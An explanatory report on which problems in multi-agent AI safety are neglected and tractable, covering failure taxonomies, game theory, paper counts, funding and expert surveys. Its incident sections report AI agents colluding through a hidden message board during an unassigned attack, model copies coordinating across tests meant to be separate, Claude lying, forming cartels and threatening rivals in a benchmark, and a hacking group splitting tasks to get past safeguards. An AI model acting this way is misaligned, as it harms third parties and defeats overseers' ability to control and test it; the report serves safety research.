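# Research priorities for the safety of interacting AI agents: which problems are neglected and which are tractable

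## Interacting AI agents and how research problems are ranked

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and a group can do harm that none would do alone. A small research field studies how this happens and how to prevent it.

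Much depends on how many principals (people or organisations) a group of agents answers to. An online shop might handle complaints with three agents: one reads the customer's message, one looks up the order and one pays the refund. All three answer to the shop, which can set their goals, read their logs and switch them off together. But if a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle, each agent answers to a different person, neither person controls both agents, and the two people want different prices. Agents that interact but answer to different principals, with no one in charge of them all, form a multi-principal system. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research of this kind, wrote in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) that most groups of agents were still teams under a single principal and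 that multi-principal systems were beginning to emerge.

### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the most widely used classification of the risks from interacting agents. It sorts failures by whether the agents share an objective and whether people want them to cooperate.

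Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together well. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Training the models on opposite rules made some failure inevitable, but each model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed a problem.

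Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer. Agents that overfish a lake until no fish remain are in conflict, even if they never fight. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

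Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others or breaks the rules of the setting. Many German petrol stations began to set prices by algorithm in 2017. In local markets with two competitors, adopting the algorithms raised profit margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. These were simple pricing programs, far less capable than today's agents.

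Progress in AI may affect the three failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill.

Behind the failures stand seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to more than one of them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, such as the lowest price its principal will accept.
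- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and customers' choices favour some kinds of agent over others, and the favoured kind may be aggressive or deceptive.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another enter feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010.
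- Commitment and trust: agents miss a deal that would benefit both sides because neither can show that it will keep its word.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: the interaction itself opens new routes of attack, such as a malicious instruction that one agent passes on to the next.

Hammond and colleagues stress that the list is not exhaustive and that its items overlap. Emergent agency is the only factor without a case study, because they knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, has adopted the same three failures and seven factors, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the factors in its account of multi-agent risk.

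### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers often use game theory to study conflict. A game is a situation in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for a player. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Take two agents, A and B, that belong to different companies and draw data from the same public website. Each can hold back its requests (cooperate) or send as many as possible (defect). If both hold back, the site runs well. If one floods the site while the other holds back, the flooder gets nearly everything. If both flood it, the site slows to a crawl. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

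| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A player that switches to cooperation from the cell with 1, 1 drops to 0, while in every other cell at least one player can gain by switching. Mutual defection is also conflict in the sense above, since another outcome is better for both players. The cell with 5, 0 is not conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, even though A exploits B there, because no change could help B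 without making A worse off.

The order and spacing of the payoffs matter more than their exact values. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives general conditions for a social dilemma, the family of games to which this one belongs. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (3 against 1), cooperating with a defector (3 against 0), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (3 against an average of 2.5). Players must also have at least one of two incentives to defect. Clifton calls these greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2), and fear, the loss from cooperating alone (1 − 0 = 1).

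In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players may defect out of fear that the other will defect or out of temptation to exploit the other's cooperation. In a related game, the Stag Hunt, only fear is at work, so an agent that confidently expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Reassurance would not be enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player that expects cooperation still gains most by defecting. Cooperation there requires changing the payoffs or binding the players.

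A small payoff table leaves out much of real negotiation, in which the parties hold private information, talk for a long time and watch each other. Clifton warns that AI systems may not behave like the theory's rational players at all. The table also leaves out people outside the game. If A and B are rival sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the payoffs can stay the same, but 3, 3 is now collusion, and the table doesn't include the customers who pay the high prices.

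### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

No funder can pay for work on every risk factor in the list, so someone has to rank the problems. A common method uses three criteria. Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Neglectedness is how little work the problem gets, or would get without extra support.

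Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, first devised the framework. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, then defined the criteria so that they multiply:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

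The middle terms cancel in the product, leaving the good done per extra dollar or per extra year of someone's work.

Neglectedness matters because the same sum enlarges a small field by a greater proportion. A million dollars enlarges a field with 10 million dollars a year by 10%, and a field with 200 million dollars a year by 0.5%. Suppose that solving either problem would do 1,000 units of good, and that doubling the work on either would solve a tenth of it. As a first approximation, a 10% increase is a tenth of a doubling, so the million dollars would solve 1% of the small field's problem and do 10 units of good. In the large field it would solve 0.05% and do half a unit, which is 20 times less. If returns diminish logarithmically, which 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the factor is about 19. The money would do as much good in the large field only if that field's problem were about twenty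 times as important or as tractable.

The arithmetic for ranking problems is simple, but its inputs are easy to get wrong. One mistake is to estimate importance for a broader problem than the one used to estimate neglectedness. For example, if someone counts only the few researchers who study collusion between language models, but credits their work with preventing every harm that interacting agents might cause, collusion will look far more pressing than it is.

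Problems can also be neglected for a good reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to stop. Such a problem should score high on neglectedness but low on tractability. Much useful effort is also indirect. Engineers who improve language models for commercial reasons may also be reducing miscoordination, but their salaries would not count as spending on multi-agent safety.

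A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, proposes dropping the third criterion, neglectedness. It defines tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, so importance times tractability already gives the value of an extra dollar. The algebra is sound, and the change removes a temptation to count the same fact twice. But it obscures whether extra money would achieve little because the field is already crowded or because nobody knows what to try, and these call for different responses from a funder.

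The Cooperative AI Foundation uses the same three criteria for its grants but judges neglectedness differently. 80,000 Hours mainly counts the people and money at work on a problem today, while the Foundation asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. A problem with hardly any researchers now may still fail the Foundation's test, because companies will need a solution next year and will pay for it. A crowded field may contain a part that nobody is going to take up. Academics often race to a result that they all consider important, and the Foundation treats such a race as a reason to spend elsewhere, since somebody will reach the result without its money.

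The two everyday examples show how the test sorts problems. If the online shop's agents sometimes refund the same order twice, the shop loses money and has a strong reason to fix the fault. If the bicycle agents fail to reach a deal that both people would have accepted, the loss falls on two people who use different products. The maker of either product might profit more from selling an agent that drives a harder bargain than from making bargaining work better for everyone.

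The Foundation's rules follow this logic. Under *Research Grants 2025* (2025), it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents. It applies the same rule to tools that the private sector could be expected to develop, according to *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, a description of one of its funding areas. Under the 2025 call, work on agents with identical objectives is also much less likely to score highly for impact, because the Foundation believes that the most important failures occur when objectives differ. Work on aligning one agent with one principal is generally outside its scope.

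The test's weakness is that it relies on a guess about other people's plans, and the Foundation admits that the answer is often hard to evaluate. Timing complicates it further, because a grant may fund something that would have happened eventually but make it happen several years sooner. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how soon the problem becomes serious.

Funding is also a poor measure of how much research is being done. Adding a million dollars to a $10 million field increases the work by 10% only if there are people ready to spend it well. In 2024 the Foundation spent less than half of its grant budget because, according to *Updates to the CAIF grant program in 2025* (2025), it failed to attract enough good proposals.

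Using the formula also means assuming that progress does good. Understanding other agents helps an agent both cooperate with them and deceive them, and an agent that can make binding commitments can use them for threats as well as promises. The Foundation therefore tries to favour what it calls differential progress, meaning research that advances the helpful uses of a capability more than the harmful ones.

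### The agendas of 2020

By 2020, researchers had studied systems of interacting programs for decades, and economists and political scientists had studied cooperation for even longer. That year, three documents set out what this research should mean for the safety of advanced AI, each starting from a different idea of what is at stake.

The earliest, from January, was by Clifton, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It put preventing catastrophic conflict first. Clifton worried that AI systems powerful enough to transform society might fight, extort one another or carry out threats, and that the losses would grow with their power. Within that aim, it emphasized credible commitments, meaning promises or threats that others have reason to believe, and peaceful bargaining between parties with private information.

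The reasoning came from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon had argued in 1995 that rational states fight for one of three reasons: they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement, they hold private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton used an example to set the last reason aside. Two countries dispute a territory worth d. One would win a war with probability p, and each side would lose c by fighting, so war is worth pd − c to that country. If both accept the same estimate of p, they can instead hold a lottery with those odds, which is worth pd to that country and saves each side c. The lottery can still fail if the countries disagree about p, which is a problem of information, or if the loser refuses to hand over the territory, which is a problem of credibility.

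Critch and Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* in June 2020. They put human survival first, and focused on extinction rather than lesser catastrophes because it is concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. They described 29 research directions and deliberately did not rank them.

The most lasting contribution of "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" is probably its classification of problems by how many people delegate to how many AI systems, from "single/single" (one person, one system) to "multi/multi" (many of each). The paper argues that the single/single case does not last, because once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will sell copies, and competitors will build their own. Even so, 12 of the paper's 29 research directions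 are single/single, and only four are multi/multi.

Critch and Krueger also asked, in effect, whether the work would be done anyway. An optimist could expect people to coordinate their use of powerful AI without special technical preparation, just as governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist could point to the flash crash, in which competing firms' algorithms interacted faster than people could respond. Critch and Krueger did not settle the question, but argued that preparing is wise either way.

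In December 2020, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, took the most hopeful view in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Their first priority was to help people and machines find arrangements that improve their joint welfare. They organised the subject around four things that cooperation needs: understanding of other agents, communication, commitments and institutions. They expected much research to continue on agents with purely common interests, but asked for more on mixed motives, where trust and deception matter. They also warned that groups can use skill at cooperation to exclude or coerce others.

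Researchers with different starting points rate the importance of the same problem differently. Dafoe and colleagues used self-driving cars negotiating lane changes to illustrate their subject. Critch and Krueger would value such a problem mainly for what it taught about more serious ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation now cites coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of an application too narrow to excite it.

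The agendas still shape the field, partly through the people who wrote them. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the detailed text of the 2026 funding call, lists all three among the work it builds on. Dafoe and Clifton are trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Clifton is also a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that has pledged the Foundation 15 million dollars. When the Foundation calls a problem neglected, it is partly repeating an argument its own trustees made in 2020.

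## How much research on interacting agents is being done

The argument that research on interacting agents is neglected has three premises: researchers publish little about the subject, funders spend little on it, and the leading AI companies, which have the most staff and computing power, have no reason to do more. If all three are true, an outside grant pays for work that would not otherwise happen. The premises were better supported in 2024 than they are in late 2026, and some of the numbers used to support them measure less than they seem to.

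### Three counts of papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and classified none of them as multi-agent safety research. The study aimed to find every such paper by reading through the companies' websites and searching titles on a preprint server for safety keywords. It included only papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies, and placed each in the single category that fitted it best. Better use of human feedback in training had 31 papers, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 19.

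*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a review published by the think tank IAPS, first reported a total of 61 papers because of a coding error, and its web page still gives that figure. After the correction, the count for multi-agent safety was still zero. However, in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the review, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy reported that the corrected search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. A co-author of the review replied that the missing papers had no keyword in the title and no link on the company's website, and accepted this as a limit of the method.

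Conmy's examples were all about interpretability, so they don't directly change the count of zero, but they do show that it is weak evidence. A search that misses half of a large category can easily miss all of a small one, and Delaney and colleagues knew of work their search had missed. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of test scenarios for cooperation in groups of agents, but a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety keyword. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, which did not describe its work as safety. The review itself warns that the zero understates what the companies were doing.

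A much larger count found 45 papers on multi-agent safety rather than none. It covered the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, accepted between 2019 and the summer of 2026. A language model read each title and abstract, classed 2,328 of the papers as AI safety, and assigned each of those to one of 17 subfields. Multi-agent safety makes up about 2% of the safety papers, while interpretability has 657. Safety as a whole grew from 9 accepted papers in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. Some subfields are smaller than multi-agent safety: scheming and deception by AI systems has 34 papers, and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, has 9.

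The count of 45 papers could be much too high or much too low. Because each paper gets only one subfield, a study of an attack that passes from agent to agent may be counted under red-teaming, which has 286 papers. Errors in separating safety papers from the rest matter even more, because 53,466 papers were classified as not about safety. If one in a thousand of those were about multi-agent safety, the true figure would be close to 100. The count also excludes workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Multi-agent safety probably makes up a few per cent of safety research at these conferences.

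The third count comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, to study how the two fields engage with each other. Only 163 of the papers engaged seriously with the other field or combined the concerns of both. A language model sorted the arguments in those 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest theme, that safe individual systems may be unsafe together, appeared in six of the 163, a count that excludes the rest of the 3,555 papers.

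The six papers are out of 163, not the full 3,555, and they measure contact between two fields rather than the amount of research. Collusion between agents does appear in the larger collection, almost entirely on the safety side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the model's sorting into themes against independent human judgement. The gap they found is narrower: very few papers bring together two warnings that can apply to the same group of agents. Ethics researchers have warned that agents built from the same components may share the same weaknesses, and safety researchers have warned that making each agent safe is not enough when many interact.

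### Work that the counts leave out

All three counts cover papers in AI safety or AI ethics. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists have written about interacting agents for much longer, usually without either label. The 2026 funding call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners traces its ideas to work from 1986.

Some researchers in this older field will also take up a safety question for very little money. In 2023 the Foundation paid for a contest in which teams trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in new Melting Pot scenarios. The contest had a prize pool of $10,000 and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. Many of the Foundation's grants have gone to established professors of game theory or machine learning, so to a large extent it is redirecting an existing discipline, which is cheaper than building a new one.

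The older work is most useful for questions whose answers stay the same when the agents are AI systems. Economists already have good accounts of when sellers can keep prices high, why bargaining fails when each side has private information, and what a binding promise changes, so the 2% figure does not mean that nobody has studied bargaining. But AI systems have properties that people and firms lack. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an AI system perfectly, so an agent may in effect face itself, and that two systems might show each other their code, which could make their promises easier to believe. The theory also cannot predict whether a particular language model, trained in a particular way, will collude when it gets the chance, so researchers have to test the model. The older literature offers least on how a bad instruction or habit spreads through a group of language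 models, and on how a few people could supervise thousands of agents.

Researchers may also have considered the subject and found it a poor use of their time. Delaney and colleagues did not judge how promising each kind of research was, and they caution that their results alone are not enough to identify good grants. Their review includes one case in which low output reflects low expectations. They found only two papers on "safety by design", which includes agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation mathematically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main champions of agent foundations, has moved away from it because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

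For multi-agent safety, timing is a more likely explanation than disappointment, because until recently there were few capable agents to study and little had gone wrong. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article by Anderson, describes three incidents from the preceding year. OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests that were meant to be separate. A hacking group got an espionage campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and giving them to different Claude agents. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which benefits if the subject looks urgent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute brought the incidents to light.

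These incidents make it hard to argue that research on group safety, unwanted coordination or multi-agent security has little value. They give much less support to research on bargaining and commitments, because in none of the three did agents negotiate on behalf of different people, fail to reach a deal or carry out a threat against each other. A sceptic can still argue that those problems get little attention because they are remote.

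### How much money goes to it

Known funding was very small until 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation has had a $15 million pledge from Macroscopic since 2021 but spent it slowly. It listed 12 grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024) and had added five more by July 2025, with another four still to be published (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The 17 published grants total about $3.7 million. Of this, $500,000 went to Carnegie Mellon University's game theory lab for advanced AI. According to the Foundation's *Announcements*, its backer promised the lab another $3 million directly, which would bring the lab's total to $3.5 million, nearly as much as all 17 grants combined.

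Particular problems received even less funding. Uppsala University had the only grant devoted mainly to coercion by AI systems, for 639,830 Swedish kronor (about $65,000). A project on how AI systems might acquire spiteful goals received £74,344.

Two larger commitments have followed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the joint call with the Foundation and other funders, worth up to $10 million. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, has committed nearly £50 million (roughly $65 million) to *Scaling Trust*, a programme to help agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims securely. This is the largest known sum for research on interacting agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), which closed in March 2026, offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million to a planned 11 to 21 teams, including three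 new research centres. Not all of this is safety research in a strict sense, since part of the money pays for open-source agents and components that businesses could also use.

For comparison, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of the main philanthropic funders gives to AI safety:

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
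| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| All 13 listed funders | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals in the last row count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another, and Coefficient Giving's billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. Still, the Foundation's 17 grants, made over more than four years, equal less than 1% of what these funders gave in 2025 alone. Even if the joint call and ARIA's programme spent all their money in 2026, their combined spending would equal about 4% of the total expected for that year.

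These figures are a minimum, because much of the relevant spending cannot be identified. Macroscopic names cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of its three priorities within AI safety, but the bulletin does not break its giving down by priority. A tenth of Macroscopic's expected $100 million would match the entire joint call. Of the 954 conference papers on safety from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Universities and companies outside that group evidently fund most published safety research from general research budgets, and they may fund research on interacting agents in the same way.

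New funding considerably weakens the argument that this research is neglected. The Foundation's published grants and the $3 million for Carnegie Mellon averaged about $1.5 million a year, so another $1 million would have increased a year's spending by two thirds. If ARIA and the joint call spend their combined $75 million over, say, three years, the same $1 million would add 4%. Claims of neglect based on budgets from before 2026 are out of date, especially for secure negotiation and verification, which ARIA is funding. The argument is stronger for coercion and spite, where visible spending is still about the cost of one researcher for a year or so.

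People are also less scarce than they were when the Cooperative AI Foundation could not find enough good proposals to spend its 2024 budget. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, 35% more than the year before, for 14 places. Doctoral students need supervisors and several years of training, though, so the applications are better evidence of interest than of research capacity.

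### What the companies have reason to do

Papers and grants leave out research that companies keep private to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research. They considered three motives: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Training a chatbot on human feedback serves all three, because the chatbot then offends fewer people, is less likely to produce something illegal, and gives better answers.

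Reputation and regulation give companies less reason to work on multi-agent safety than on the safety of single systems. When harm comes from the interaction between several companies' systems, responsibility is less clear than when one company's system fails, so no single company's reputation suffers much and lawmakers struggle to write a rule. The research may also require rivals to test their systems together, which could expose trade secrets or raise antitrust concerns. Only usefulness favours the work, since customers will want agents that deal well with other agents. Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies were unlikely to become much more motivated, and that progress could be slow without outside money.

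That forecast has proved only partly correct, because all three companies have since made work on interacting agents public. Google DeepMind has published a framework for the safety of large networks of agents and a study of the traps that agents can encounter in hostile environments. Anthropic has run experiments on groups of Claude agents, and OpenAI's researchers presented the Hugging Face attack at a security conference. In an early sign of interest, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, as Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024.

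The forecast went wrong because it treated multi-agent safety as a single problem. In each of Anderson's incidents, all the agents ran on one company's models, so blame was easy to assign and the company had the usual concern for its reputation. The same would be true of the online shop with its three agents. The 2024 reasoning still looks sound for the buyer's and seller's agents haggling over a bicycle, because each company can blame the other.

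Companies appear to do little multi-agent testing before they release a model. As of late August 2026, Anderson knew of only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in any system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. One was a set of basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Google DeepMind also says that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation.

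Vending Bench Arena has already proved useful. In this test, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, the behaviour disappeared. A company will evidently act on a multi-agent test when its own model's results are embarrassing, but it has much less reason to build a test that would mainly expose a problem between its customers and another company's.

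### Whether the market will pay

Companies may fund the research themselves if customers want agents that deal well with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners accept that this will happen for some problems, but that others will "fall through the gaps". In their joint call, they ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, which is the Foundation's usual test.

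The market objection is convincing for miscoordination within one company's team of agents, such as the online shop's double refunds. AI companies already train agents to work under a coordinating agent so that a group can split up a large task. Companies also have good reason to protect their own agents from attack, but less reason to care about attacks that pass through their agents to reach someone else.

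Companies that profit from collusion have no commercial reason to prevent it. A petrol station that bought a remedy would be paying to reduce its own margins. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to failed bargains like the one over the bicycle. Companies also have little commercial reason to supervise a whole population of agents, because each company sees only its own agents and would pay for a system that mostly benefited others.

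Commercial work on cooperation can increase the danger. OpenAI had invested in better teamwork among its agents, and they carried that teamwork over to the Hugging Face attack, which nobody had assigned. The company believes that training agents as subordinates was an important reason they deferred to other agents during the attack. According to Anderson, some of the agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same.

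## What experts and funders think can be solved

A neglected problem is worth funding only if more work would help solve it. The most direct evidence on this comes from a 2025 survey in which specialists judged what another $10 million would achieve in their areas. In June 2026, a group of funders offered up to $10 million for research on interacting agents, and their conditions show which problems they consider ready for funding.

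### The survey of 53 specialists

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. The list had 105 areas in 20 categories, and each specialist chose the categories closest to their own expertise and rated only the areas in those.

For each area, the specialists marked how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

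- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra, targeted spending over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's "promise" out of 25. An area where everyone answered "agree" to both statements would score 16.

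Multiplying the ratings resembles the 80,000 Hours formula, but the ratings measure how strongly the specialists agreed with a statement. Two areas can both get 5 for importance even if solving one would prevent ten times as much harm as solving the other. The specialists were also not asked about neglectedness, though it can affect their tractability ratings. Because the tractability statement specifies a fixed sum of money, a high rating may mean that a problem is easy or only that few people have tried to solve it.

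Twenty-nine areas received too few ratings to rank, which left 76. Nine of those deal with interaction between agents, or between agents and people:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |
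| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4–5 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 5–7 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 6 |
| 56 | Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.25 | 4 |
| 57 | Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 | 4–5 |
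| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 | 4–5 |

The top six areas in the table belong to a category called "multi-agent interactions", and the other three belong to "cooperative AI and mechanism design". Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested players to a good result. Peer incentives are rewards or penalties that agents give one another. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a short web version of the results, states that all multi-agent research areas rank in the top 30, but this is true only of the "multi-agent interactions" category.

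Most of the gap between the two categories comes from importance, which averages 4.4 in the first and 3.0 in the second, while tractability averages 4.0 and 3.6. The raters apparently thought researchers could make progress on rules for cooperation but doubted that this would prevent severe harm. The question's wording may have contributed to the gap. It asked about deaths and economic damage, which are more obvious results of a cyberattack than of a failure to reach a deal, although a failed deal between two armed states could also kill people.

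Some problems were not rated separately. Private information shared an area with transparency and communication, which ranked 16th. Contracts between agents came under peer incentives, which ranked 56th, and resistance to coercion was one of many topics under metrics and evaluations, which ranked 7th. A funder therefore can't tell from the ratings whether specialists would fund work on bargaining or threats.

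### Important but hard to move

O'Brien and colleagues also listed nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Access control for models had the widest gap, scoring 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Most of the nine areas concern securing models and the computers they run on, for example by protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. The rest concern understanding or supervising a model. O'Brien and colleagues think work in these nine areas probably needs larger programmes lasting several years.

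No multi-agent area is on the list. Even collusion, which had the lowest tractability of the six higher-ranked areas, got 3.80, close to "agree".

Slow progress on confidential computing, one item on the list, could still hold back research on interacting agents. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a computation private and protect it from tampering. It scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The same kind of hardware can be used to verify which software a machine is running, which might help an agent show a stranger that it will keep a promise. If the hardware takes years to mature, the forms of trust that depend on it will take years too.

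### How much the ratings can bear

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and about one in ten took part. They gave 546 assessments, roughly five per area. With so few raters, a single answer can change a ranking considerably. Six people rated the tractability of multi-agent security, and if one of them had answered 2 instead of 4, the area would have dropped from 8th to 17th. The order of the multi-agent areas between 7th and 18th place therefore means very little. Even in the survey's top area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, only three people rated importance, all giving it a 5.

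The specialists rated a whole category at a time, so much the same group of about seven people must have produced all six high scores. The scores therefore reflect one small group's opinion of its own field rather than six separate pieces of evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues made this worse by mainly inviting first authors from papers they had picked as examples of each area. Many of the people who judged whether multi-agent research deserves another $10 million could therefore expect to apply for it. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check them for bias. Self-interest can't fully explain the ratings, though, because some specialists gave their own subjects low scores. Those who rated research on how neural networks settle on a solution during training gave it 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability.

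The ratings also predate the incidents that Anderson describes and the large new grants, since the specialists answered between December 2024 and March 2025. The incidents are probably further evidence that the problems are important. But another $10 million would have to compete with the new grants for the same researchers, which may make the problems less tractable as the survey defined tractability.

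### Where multi-agent risk stands among other risks

A much larger panel has compared multi-agent risk with other dangers from AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers including a team at MIT. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers.

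The experts considered 24 risks, including multi-agent risk, defined as harm from agents' incentives (conflict or collusion) or from the structure of a group (such as cascading failures). For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. For multi-agent risk, 109 of the experts said they had the relevant expertise, compared with about seven who rated multi-agent research for O'Brien and colleagues.

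Multi-agent risk was not among the five risks the experts rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Even then, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Multi-agent risk was not one of those five, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%, so the panel put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe at between 5% and 10%.

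That figure is high for a five-year period, and it may be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI.

Multi-agent risk's place outside the top five doesn't contradict the high importance ratings in the earlier survey, because the two studies set different thresholds for harm. A failure of trading agents that cost $20 billion would count as severe harm for O'Brien and colleagues but not as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues. The 24 risks also overlap. An expert might reasonably have counted a cyberattack coordinated by a group of agents under cyberattacks, which would leave less harm to attribute to multi-agent risk.

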